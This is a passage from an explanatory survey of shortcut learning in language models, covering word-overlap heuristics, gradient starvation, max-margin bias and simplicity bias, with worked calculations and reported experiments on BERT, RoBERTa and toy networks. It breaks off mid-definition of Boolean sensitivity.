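People did not show this imbalance. Crowdworkers scored 75% when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, so the examples that break the rules are not inherently harder.

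BERT did not always follow the rules. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But it scored 39% when the premise joined two subjects with "and" and the hypothesis turned one of them into the object. A model that relied only on word overlap would have scored 0% on both.

The zero is unlikely to come from an inability to tell subjects from objects. Earlier work found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires the distinction. McCoy and colleagues suspect that MNLI did too little to train BERT to use it. Even the 261 examples that break the overlap rule may not have helped much, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right and still keep the overlap rule if it adds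 a second crude rule, that such a mismatch means contradiction.

Two cues combined in this way are harder to detect than one. Swapping two nouns in that premise would reveal that the model did not understand the sentence, but a tester who only deleted "don't" would see the prediction change correctly and might conclude that it did.

### From a cue in the data to a cue in the model

A model doesn't necessarily use every cue in its training data. In *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, Huang and Zhu (2021) check whether a model uses a cue by comparing its accuracy on test examples that contain the cue with its accuracy on the rest. A simple word-based classifier was 30.3 percentage points more accurate on SNLI examples containing "sleeping" than on other examples, while RoBERTa was only 4.9 points more accurate. The check is imperfect, though,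 because examples with "sleeping" might just be easier.

Serrano and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing examples that contain the same cue words. For each of SNLI's three labels, they took the 50 words most strongly linked to it, leaving out very common words such as "the". RoBERTa was more accurate when such a word appeared with its usual label than when it appeared with another, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁶. The result was similar for duplicate questions from Quora, but mixed for a third dataset with weaker word-label links. These tests show that the models had learned some of the bias in the data, but the probability does not measure the size of the effect.

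Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, tried to observe the reliance directly. They ranked words by how strongly and how often they went with a label, using

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y)),

and called the top 5% the "head" of the ranking. They then used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, on a BERT model. In 25.3% of MNLI training examples, the word with the largest contribution was in the head. In 66.0%, at least one of the top three was. For FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence, the figures were 10.8% and 31.4%.

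These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The head consists largely of stop words, punctuation, numbers and negations, which make up far more than 5% of ordinary text, so a word picked at random would often be in it too. The method also measured contributions only in the final classifier, which received BERT's output rather than the words themselves. BERT had already mixed information from the whole input into its representation of each word, so a large contribution from "not" could include information about other words.

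Du and colleagues also found that models learn examples with strong cues early. They scored every MNLI example for how much it encouraged shortcut learning, split the set in half by score, and trained BERT on the high-scoring half first. Accuracy on separate test examples rose quickly during training on that half, then fell during training on the other. The finding is plausible, but it follows partly from how the score is defined, because an example scores higher when the explanation of the model's prediction is similar after one pass through the data and at the end of training. The next section discusses how gradients might cause a cue learned early to hold back the learning of others.

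Their most convincing experiment used a cue they planted themselves. They added a double quotation mark to the hypotheses of a random 10% of the entailment examples in MNLI, then trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on the modified data. Its accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed (82.0%, versus 82.4% without the cue). But when they added the mark to every example in a difficult test set, the model labelled all of them as entailment, so its accuracy on the other two labels was 0%.

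This matches both halves of the prediction. Adding a meaningless mark flipped the answer, and once the mark was there, nothing else in either sentence could change it. However, few natural words are as reliable a cue as this mark, which was almost absent from the rest of the data and, where it did appear, almost always went with entailment. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted cues of varying strength in restaurant and business reviews and found that the cues influenced BERT's predictions less as their link to the label weakened.

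Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises to change the label while leaving the hypothesis alone, which allows a direct comparison of a bag-of-words model and a neural one on natural cues. A bag-of-words model that saw both sentences got only 16% of the edited SNLI examples right, about half of what guessing would achieve. This suggests that it often kept its old answer, as the invented classifier did. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the same examples. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bag-of-words model, because the researchers chose examples that either it or a hypothesis-only RoBERTa had originally got right. Even so, RoBERTa was clearly not deciding from the hypothesis alone.

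### Cues that a good model needs

Joshi and colleagues call cues like "not" necessary but not sufficient, so a good model reacts to the word too. The predicted overreaction to "not" therefore shows up only in edits that add or remove the word but keep the correct answer, such as changing "outdoors" to "not indoors".

The same word can be necessary in one example and irrelevant in another. If the premise says that a woman was happy and the hypothesis says that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the contradiction comes from "angrily", and deleting "not" doesn't remove it. A tester therefore can't use a list of suspicious words to decide which edits a model should ignore.

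Word overlap is also a necessary cue on this view, because replacing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis with an unrelated one usually breaks the entailment. Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction by erasing information about a cue from RoBERTa's representations. Erasing a planted "!!" had little effect on accuracy, but erasing word overlap reduced it sharply, apparently because the model needed to combine overlap with other evidence.

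A model might react to "not" and ignore the words around it for two reasons. Its training data may have linked "not" so closely to one label that the model relies on the word too much. Or the model may never have learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negative, even if the data contained no such link.

Joshi and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in a study of word overlap. They trained RoBERTa only on examples with high overlap, with each label equally common, so that overlap could not predict the label. The model still did poorly on examples with low overlap, especially entailments. Those often depend on knowledge that the high-overlap examples had not required, such as that northern Canada is cold. A model can therefore miss a change of meaning without using a shortcut, because it never learned what the changed words imply.

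## How can one learned cue stop a model from learning another?

A model may fail to learn what a word implies even when its training data contain enough examples to learn from. One proposed reason is gradient starvation. Once the model can use one cue to classify an example correctly, the loss on that example is small, so gradient descent barely adjusts the weights for the example's other features.

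### How a large margin weakens the signal

For a classifier with two labels, such as the invented one that read only hypotheses, the margin m is the score in favour of the correct label. It equals s when the answer is contradiction and −s when it is entailment. The cross-entropy loss on the example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and gradient descent changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to

y · xᵢ · σ(−m), where σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + eᵐ).

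Here y is +1 for contradiction and −1 for entailment, and xᵢ is the value of feature i, such as 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The last factor, which scales how much the example changes the weights, is one minus the probability of the correct label. It is the same for every feature in the example, and it falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. So if "not" alone gives a sentence a margin of 5, that sentence changes the weight of every other feature about 75 times less than it did at the start, however informative the feature is.

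A small calculation shows how this can make a model undersensitive. Suppose every training example contains a cue with value 3 and a second feature with value 1, so the cue stands out more in the model's input, and both always point to the correct label. If both weights start at zero, the cue's contribution to the margin grows nine times as fast as the second feature's, because its weight grows three times as fast and multiplies a value three times as large. When the margin reaches 5, the cue supplies 4.5 of it and the second feature 0.5. Without the cue, the same amount of training would have raised the second feature's contribution to 2.6. In the model trained with both, reversing only the second feature would lower the margin from 5 to 4, and the model would keep its answer with 98% confidence.

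Counter-examples limit the effect because a confident mistake has a large pull, 0.993 at a margin of −5. Suppose a model has learned a single cue that is right in a share p of the examples containing it. Its probability for the cue's usual label settles at p, so each example that fits the cue has a pull of 1 − p and each counter-example has a pull of p. These pulls all act in the same direction on a second feature that is always right, and their average is 2p(1 − p).

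This formula gives very different results for two of the cues discussed earlier. For "nobody", with 13 exceptions in 2,381 SNLI examples, the average pull would fall from 0.5 to 0.011, a factor of 46. For the lexical-overlap rule, with 261 exceptions in 2,419 MNLI examples, it would fall only to 0.19, a factor of 2.6. Even if a model handled half of those exceptions with the crude rule about mismatched negation, about a fifth of the original pull would remain. These rough figures, for a two-label model with one learned cue, suggest that starvation could well explain why a model ignores the words around "nobody", but that BERT's failures on HANS need some further cause.

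### Rare features and weak features

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer that learns to separate two classes. Every example of the first class contains a feature A, a fraction f of them also contains a feature B, and neither occurs in the second class. B is therefore perfect evidence whenever it is present. Suppose training stops once the network gives every example of the first class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Then its probability for an input that contains only B is at most

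σ(f · log((1 − δ) / δ)).

If B is present in 10% of the examples and training stops at 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%.

Most of this bound comes from B's rarity. A feature present in a tenth of the examples gets at most about a tenth of the updates, and the proof uses only that difference. Starvation in the stricter sense slows the learning of B further, because examples with both features produce smaller updates once A has raised their margin. The bound loosens with further training, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe the effect as slower learning. But learning can be extremely slow, since the bound permits 99% confidence in B alone only when the network's confidence in A is within about 10⁻²⁰ of certainty.

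They also ran an experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, brightening every dog and darkening every cat. A network trained on these pictures perfectly classified new ones altered in the same way, but got only 43.2% of the unmodified photographs right. They conclude that brightness starved all the other features. The result shows that the network relied on brightness, but not that it failed to learn about whiskers or ears, because a network that had learned about them but gave them less weight could also misclassify the unmodified photographs.

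Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory, in which a feature's strength matters as well as its frequency. They study very wide networks, whose output stays close to a linear function of the parameters throughout training. For such a network, one can write down a matrix of how each parameter affects the output on each training example, with the sign reversed for one of the two classes. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions. Each direction is a feature j with a strength sⱼ, and zⱼ measures the network's response to it. Writing zⱼ* for the response at the end of training, feature i starves feature j if

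dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0.

A theorem proves that when training examples couple two features, making the stronger feature even stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the weaker one.

Their formula for the trained network shows why:

zⱼ* = (sⱼ² / λ) · Σᵢ uᵢⱼ αᵢ.

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and uᵢⱼ is the amount of feature j in example i. The pull that example i still has at the end of training is αᵢ, the same σ(−m) as before. A stronger cue raises the margins, which shrinks the pulls that support the weaker feature. Adding weight decay with λ = 0.1 to the two-feature classifier above produces the same effect. When both features have value 1, each contributes 1.06 to the final margin. Raising the cue's value to 3 cuts the other feature's contribution to 0.34.

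The theorem assumes conditions far from those of a language model. Besides near-linearity, two labels and weight decay, it requires each feature to belong almost entirely to a single example, with only a little overlap. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the reasoning extends to more features and classes. Their experiments use ordinary networks, but only on images and toy data.

Another difficulty is that these features are directions in the space of the network's parameters rather than words, and one direction may combine the effects of many words. Two cues that always occurred together would count as one feature. Even if the theory holds for a text model, someone would have to work out which words each direction represents before using the theory to identify an edit that the model will ignore.

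Pezeshki and colleagues make the link to undersensitivity explicit by listing excessive invariance among the possible consequences of starvation. They say that networks could become "invariant to task-relevant changes in the input". In their example, a network learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When a small shift made it possible to divide the crescents with a straight line, the network used mainly the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this.

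### A delay or a lasting preference?

That last result is surprising if starvation only slows learning. The gradient from a correctly classified example shrinks but never reaches zero, so a starved feature might eventually catch up. Whether it does depends on which solution gradient descent approaches.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers trained without weight decay on data that some linear classifier can label perfectly. As training continues, the weights grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the remaining gradient, so they drive the weights toward this solution.

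Whether training can overcome starvation depends on whether the data contain counter-examples to the cue. In the calculation with values 3 and 1, where the cue is always right, the maximum-margin solution keeps the nine-to-one split, so no amount of training helps. If the data also include one example in which the cue points to the wrong label and the second feature to the right one, the maximum-margin solution gives the cue no weight, so starvation only delays learning of the second feature.

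The second feature could take a very long time to catch up. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss after t training steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while for almost every dataset the distance to the maximum-margin solution shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. If those rates held exactly, going from a thousand steps to a million would make the loss a thousand times smaller but only halve the distance. Someone who used the loss to decide when to end training would stop long before the second feature had caught up.

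It is also unclear how well the result applies to language models, which people usually train with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Soudry and colleagues warn that switching to Adam changes the solution that training approaches. But *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites later proofs that Adam similarly tends toward solutions with large margins.

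Puli and colleagues argue that this preference is itself the problem. They generated data in which one coordinate of the input always equals the label. A second coordinate, ten times as large, is a shortcut that matches the label in 90% of training examples. The other 298 coordinates are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier got under 40% of the test examples right, which is worse than guessing.

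About 100 of this classifier's 1,000 training examples contradicted the shortcut. In training, its loss was around 10⁻⁹ and it labelled all of those examples correctly, but it did so by memorizing their random noise. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the correct label and about 30% of the time when it did not.

The classifier memorized the exceptions because the maximum-margin solution is the one that reaches a given margin with the smallest weights. The shortcut has a large scale, so a small weight on it yields a large margin. With enough noise coordinates, a classifier can also fit a few exceptions without much disturbing the other examples. Using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions can therefore require smaller weights than relying on the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the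 shortcut than on the perfect feature if the shortcut's scale and the number of noise coordinates are large enough and the exceptions are few enough. Under these conditions, training for longer brings the classifier closer to the wrong solution.

Puli and colleagues also criticize the starvation theory. Their data violate an assumption behind Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem, yet the penalty on large outputs derived from that theorem still works on these data. Puli and colleagues attribute the penalty's success to more even margins across examples, since a classifier that uses only the perfect feature gives every example the same margin.

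In both accounts, the problem arises because cross-entropy rewards large margins. The accounts agree about cues with no counter-examples but differ about cues that have some. On the starvation account, the model gets too little signal to learn the second feature. On the other account, the counter-examples give a strong signal, but the model can fit them by memorizing. In SNLI, it would memorize the 13 exceptions to "nobody" using other details of those sentences. If so, adding a few counter-examples to the training data might not help much, because the model could memorize those too.

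### Evidence from text

A direct test would be to train a model twice on the same text, once with a cue and once without it, and measure how much gradient reaches a second feature each time. Most studies that use text measure accuracy instead.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, come fairly close to the first half of that design. They built pairs of SQuAD questions in which only one version has a shortcut. In one example, the passage includes the fact that Forbes rated Beyonce the most powerful female musician, and the question is who was named "the most influential music girl". The hard version also mentions a person called Lisa, so the model has to recognize the paraphrase. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so the model can just pick the only person mentioned.

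They then varied the share of shortcut questions in the training set from 0% to 90%. As the share rose, BERT's F1 score on hard test questions fell, and the score of BiDAF, an older reading model, fell from 69 to 55. In separate runs, BERT reached an F1 of 90 after 250 training steps on shortcut questions and after 350 on hard ones. When the researchers let only some of the 768 units in BERT's last layer influence the answer, BERT reached an F1 of 91 with 96 units on shortcut questions but needed 384 on hard ones.

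The order of learning also fits the account. BiDAF's scores on shortcut questions rose quickly in the first 300 steps, well ahead of its scores on hard ones. When only 10% of the training questions had shortcuts, the gap peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24. When 90% had them, the score on hard questions stayed roughly level for the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues guess that the few questions still unsolved by then gave too weak a training signal for the model to learn paraphrases.

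That guess is close to gradient starvation, but they didn't measure gradients, and the design allows a simpler explanation. Every training set had about 6,300 questions, so one with 90% shortcut questions had only about 630 hard ones. A model might do badly on paraphrases only because it has seen few questions that require them. Training another model on those 630 alone would show how much harm the shortcut questions do.

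Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, avoids this problem by using artificial data made, like text, of discrete symbols. Each input has a cue with two possible values and a second symbol with up to 500 possible values. The second symbol always determines the label, but the cue predicts it correctly only some of the time. The table gives the average number of training steps that linear networks needed to classify everything correctly when the second symbol had 500 possible values.

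| How often the cue is right | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| **96%** | 11,127 | 792 |
| **90%** | 7,912 | 550 |
| **75%** | 4,321 | 399 |
| **50% (useless)** | 576 | 367 |

The second symbol is equally informative in every row, so the extra steps come from the cue. A cue that was right 96% of the time made learning 19 times slower in the one-layer network and about twice as slow in the three-layer one. Chiang also tracked the weights of a two-layer network. The weights on the cue grew first, and the network classified everything correctly only after the weights on the exceptional symbols overtook them. This is good evidence of interference, although Chiang attributes it to simplicity bias and did not record gradients. The cue only delayed learning, since the networks did eventually learn the second symbol.

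Pretraining the two-layer network to predict the cue from the second symbol shortened the delay. With a 96% cue, the steps needed fell from 1,953 to 857. Chiang found a related effect in real text, using a hate-speech dataset in which mentions of minority groups were a cue for the hateful label. Without pretraining, the model wrongly flagged 46.3% of harmless comments that mentioned these groups. When it was pretrained to predict randomly hidden words, but never the mentions, the rate was 32.5%. When it also had to predict the mentions, with the same number of words hidden, the rate was 25.7%. Predicting a cue from its context seems to teach a model about the context before fine-tuning begins. The calculations above, which start from zero weights, may therefore overstate starvation in pretrained models such as BERT.

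More recent work applies the idea to individual tokens in a model's output. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that common phrases and syntax use up the "optimization budget" in fine-tuning before the model learns the rarer tokens that correct reasoning depends on. They write this as an inequality in which the average gradient is much larger for an easy token than for a hard one, and cite Pezeshki and colleagues in support.

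They report no measurement of this inequality, and the original mechanism implies the reverse once the model has learned the easy tokens. A token predicted with 99% probability has a pull of 0.01, and one predicted with 20% probability has a pull of 0.8. Easy tokens could still dominate if there were enough of them, since a thousand of the first kind have about the same total pull as twelve of the second. But then different predictions would be competing with each other, whereas starvation in the original sense means that pieces of evidence for the same prediction compete.

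Other researchers do compute gradients, but for different purposes. The training method in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) flags an example as encouraging shortcuts if its gradient points in a different direction from those on held-out data and is concentrated on the final answer. This may help find such examples, but it does not test whether one cue weakens the signal for another. A weak gradient does not prove starvation either, because gradients can shrink even when the model has not learned a cue. Godey and Artzi (2026) found in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a language model's output layer suppresses 95% to 99% of the gradient's size, because it has to compress a signal about the whole vocabulary into far fewer dimensions.

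The most direct measurements come from Zhao and Du's *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026). They trained a small transformer on artificial code and recorded the gradients for syntax tokens such as "=" and for variable names. The gradients for variables stayed low at first, even though the loss was high, then rose suddenly as the model began to learn which variable referred to which. Blocking the gradients from syntax tokens or removing redundant syntax from the data made this happen sooner, while adding noise to the gradients for variables delayed it.

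Zhao and Du call this gradient starvation, but in the original account the gradient fades because the model already has the right answer and the loss is low. In their mechanism, it fades while the model is still wrong. A transformer's attention gives each token a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The gradient that would raise a token's attention score is proportional to the weight the token already has. If a syntax token's score is 5 points higher than the relevant variable's, the variable's weight is below 0.007, and its score gets almost no gradient.

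The suppression was also temporary. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with published training snapshots, the updates to attention at first had almost no component that would link a variable to its source. That component began to rise steadily at around step 20,000 of 143,000. A fully trained model might therefore have overcome this kind of suppression, at least for common patterns, but a short fine-tuning run could end before that happens.

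## Why do networks settle for the simplest cue?

Gradient starvation describes how a cue that a model has already learned holds back others, but it doesn't explain why the model learned that cue first. In the two-feature calculation above, the cue dominated because its value was assumed to be three times the other feature's. Simplicity bias is one possible explanation. If trained networks tend to fit data with simple functions, they should favor the cue that supports the simplest rule.

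Starvation concerns how features interact during training, and the feature that starves the others may itself be complicated. Simplicity bias concerns the function that training arrives at, whatever the mechanism. Starvation may cause simplicity bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed this explanation but find the conditions of that theory hard to interpret.

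### Several meanings of "simple"

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. Suppose the feature is a single number. If one class has positive values and the other negative ones, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the line, separating them takes four cuts, so the feature is more complex.

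Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length, treating learning as a way to transmit the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible. A rule then takes L + N · c bits, where L is the length of its description and c is the average number of bits needed to correct its prediction on one example. A crude rule has a small L and a large c, so it takes the fewest bits when there are few examples. A longer and more accurate rule takes fewer bits once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in c.

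Suppose, for illustration, that a rule that is always right takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a single cue. "Nobody" has so few exceptions in SNLI that correcting its errors takes about 0.05 bits per example, so the better rule would give a shorter total description only after about 20,000 examples. The lexical-overlap rule has far more exceptions in MNLI and takes about 0.49 bits per example to correct, which lowers the threshold to about 2,000 examples. "Nobody" was also the harder cue to dislodge in the earlier starvation calculation.

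Marty and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten digits in which colour was a shortcut and small watermarks were a more complex cue. The dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976.

Morwani and colleagues define simplicity in a way that is close to undersensitivity. They call a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in input space. Replacing everything outside those directions with values from another example leaves the output about the same, even though a second network could classify well using only the part that was replaced.

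Other measures of simplicity are based on the order in which networks learn patterns. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that a language model's predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of triples. Separate work finds that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Biderman and colleagues point out that neither finding straightforwardly generalizes the other, and that both might come from a bias towards patterns that are common in the data. Boolean sensitivity, covered in the next section, is another measure.

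These measures can give different results. In Chiang's artificial data, a linear network can use either the cue or the second symbol, so the two are equally simple by the count of linear pieces. But using the second symbol means learning up to 500 separate associations, which take much longer to describe than the cue, and the networks did learn them later.

### One simple feature against 49 complex ones

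Shah and colleagues built tasks in which they knew every feature. In one task, each example consists of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to classify every example correctly. One number separates the two classes with a single threshold, while each of the other 49 needs four. They also rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single input to the network.

To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised one group of features at a time by swapping in values from other examples. This breaks the link between the group and the label but keeps the values realistic. They then measured AUC, which shows how well the network's scores separate the classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

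Randomising the simple feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, while randomising all 49 complex features at once left it at 1.00. Randomising the complex features also left the scores essentially unchanged, which is a stricter form of invariance than an unchanged decision. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide network did so even with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they used them to reach 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent.

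The same thing happened with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit. Randomising the vehicles left their AUC at 1.00, although one of the classifiers, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

This invariance counts as undersensitivity only if people intended the label to mean the vehicle. A zero above a truck never appeared in training, and nothing in the task determines whether the digit or the vehicle should decide the label. In language tasks, people usually do intend the label to depend on meaning. An inference label, for example, should depend on what the sentences mean, not on whether one of them contains "not".

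Preferring the simple feature doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary test data when every feature predicts the label perfectly. So Shah and colleagues made the simple feature right only 95% of the time and kept 49 features that were more complex but always right. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network. Even the best networks relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 94% to 95% on new data.

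A theorem in the same paper covers a network with one hidden layer and a smaller task, with one simple feature and one three-band feature. The weights on the simple feature grow, while those on the three-band feature stay close to their random starting values. This is probably because one class occupies the middle band and the other occupies both outer bands, so the examples on the left and right push a weight near zero in opposite directions and nearly cancel. The three-band feature therefore gets a weak signal from the first step, before the network has learned anything that could starve it, and starvation could then keep the signal weak.

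Training for longer may not make a network use more complex features. Morwani and colleagues prove that, if training converges, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only the feature that separates the classes with a single cut, however many complex features there are. The proof assumes that the features are independent within each class and that the simple feature has a wide enough gap between the classes.

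Training favours a large score relative to the size of the weights, and a complex feature takes more weight to produce the same score. A network can therefore rely on the simplest cue despite the preference for large margins, even though using every feature would keep the examples further from its decision boundary.

Most of the remedies that Shah and colleagues tried failed. Changing the optimizer, the activation function or the scale of the starting weights made no difference, and neither did penalizing large weights or using dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Combining several networks didn't help when the simple feature was noisy, because they all relied on it and made the same mistakes. Training the image classifiers on deliberately perturbed pictures raised their accuracy on such pictures from about 0% to at least 98%, but their predictions still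 didn't depend on the vehicles.

Starting from a network that already used the complex features helped somewhat. After further training on data with a simple feature added, the network used both kinds. When the researchers mixed its starting weights with an equal or larger share of random weights, it ended up using only the simple feature. Fine-tuning a language model also starts from learned weights, so the extreme result may not carry over to it.

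### When an easy cue beats a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied reliability more systematically. Their inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can read, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires combining several inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50% to 100%. They then tested a five-layer network on inputs in which one feature at a time no longer predicted the label.

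The network used the hard feature when the easy one was a poor guide, but relied on the easy one even when that was right only 80% of the time. It was trained on only 256 examples, and under the description-length account, more data might have reversed this preference. But networks trained on the 40,000 examples in Shah and colleagues' noisy task still relied on the less reliable feature.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually less reliable. They made the shortcut more available mainly by multiplying it by a larger factor before mixing both into a 100-dimensional input.

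The features were correlated and both informative, so even a statistically optimal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues calculated that extent and counted only the excess as bias. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied more on it than on the more predictive feature. The bias grew with the number of layers, and linear models showed little of it. In a test with images, a standard classifier relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a small square, even when the square's colour was more predictive.

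According to a theorem about simplified two-layer networks, a network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product a · μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance between its average values for the two classes. Taken literally, the network would rely more on a feature that is right 80% of the time than on one that is right 90% of the time once the first feature's amplification is about 1.5 times as large.

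The result for linear models differs from the earlier calculation, in which a linear classifier gave the larger cue nine times the influence of the other, because both cues in that calculation were always right. The classifier could therefore keep raising every margin. Here both features are sometimes wrong, so training a linear model settles on one best set of weights, which cancels out the difference in scale.

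Amplifying a feature does not make it simpler when simplicity is measured by the number of linear pieces. So networks can prefer a cue for reasons other than simplicity, at least on that measure. In text, the equivalent of an amplified feature might be a cue that occurs many times in a passage, but none of these experiments used text.

The order in which networks learn features seems to explain only part of an easy feature's advantage. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. Even when a network learned the hard feature first, the easy one explained more of the variation in its internal activity. That gap disappeared when the researchers counted every pattern of the inputs behind the hard feature, which suggests that the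 many ways to represent a hard feature also matter. The networks reported both features correctly, so a feature can take up little of a network's activity without the network ignoring it.

### What is simple to a pretrained language model?

In raw text, checking for the word "the" is simpler than finding the main verb. But a pretrained model may already represent both features, in which case it is unclear which is simpler for the model to use.

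In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". The two rules gave opposite labels for the test sentences. A model that had learned the rule about "the" would give the same label if only the form of the main verb changed.

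The researchers first checked that each model could learn each feature on its own. Models pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words could often learn the grammatical features but mostly relied on the surface ones. Only the standard RoBERTa model, pretrained on about 30 billion words, used the grammatical rule with some regularity. The sentences were the same for every model, so the text alone can't explain which features a model used. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that complex features take less additional information to describe after pretraining.

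In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) looked for simplicity bias during pretraining. As BERT trains, some of its attention heads (the parts that determine which words influence which) start to focus on grammatical neighbours, such as a verb's object. This happens abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at BLiMP, a test of whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly altered, ungrammatical one.

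The researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention to grammatical neighbours. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 1.77 | 74% |
| **Rewarded throughout** | 2.39 | 74% |
| **Penalised throughout** | 2.02 | 67% |
| **Penalised for the first 3,000 steps** | 1.75 | 75% |

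Penalising grammatical attention throughout training made the model less able to detect small grammatical changes. A brief penalty at the start slightly improved the loss, although that advantage faded with longer training. When the penalty lasted much longer, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came, even after the researchers removed the penalty. Early learning can therefore affect what a model is able to learn later.

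Chen and colleagues interpret this as simplicity bias: the grammatical structure is a simple strategy that crowds out a useful alternative. Their experiment is better evidence that the two strategies compete than that the grammatical structure is the simpler one. When they suppressed the structure, the alternative appeared at around 6,000 steps, long before the structure normally does. They compare this alternative to treating the text as a bag of words, and it looks like the simpler strategy if simpler strategies are learned first. They call the structure simple partly because people can interpret it, and partly because one measure of the model's complexity fell just before it appeared.

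### Simple because the model learned it?

Such cases show how the explanation can become circular. If researchers call a feature simple because a model learned it, they cannot then use its simplicity to explain why the model learned it. The theory would fit any result, whether or not the model took a shortcut.

Whether word overlap counts as a simple cue depends on the network. A classifier that gives each word a fixed weight can use the word "not", but it cannot check whether two sentences share words, because that requires comparing them. A transformer's attention makes such comparisons easy. Someone who calls overlap simple only after BERT's errors on HANS show that the model uses it has not predicted those errors.

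The measures avoid this problem to different degrees. Shah and colleagues fixed the number of linear pieces when they built the data, so their results could have proved them wrong. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks preferred the features that a linear classifier could most easily read from them before training. Marty and colleagues estimate description length from how quickly a network learns each feature by itself. Their measure can't explain why a feature is easy to learn, but it can be used to predict which of two features a network will rely on when both are present. The order in which features appear during a single training run doesn't provide an independent check of this kind.

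In natural text, a preference for simple patterns can be hard to distinguish from a preference for common ones, because simple patterns tend to be common too. Shah and colleagues' tasks avoided this problem by including every feature in every example, so the simple feature did not win by being more common. Nobody designs the features of ordinary text either, so predicting which one a model will use requires an independent measure of how easily the pretrained model can extract each of them.

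## Are transformers biased towards functions that ignore most edits?

Boolean sensitivity is the measure of simplicity closest to undersensitivity, because it counts the edits that change a function's output. Several studies suggest that transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, favour functions that respond to few edits. Most of the evidence comes from strings of random bits, where researchers can work out the correct answer after every possible edit.

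### Counting the edits that matter

Take a function f that gives one of two labels to every string x of N bits. Its Boolean sensitivity at x is

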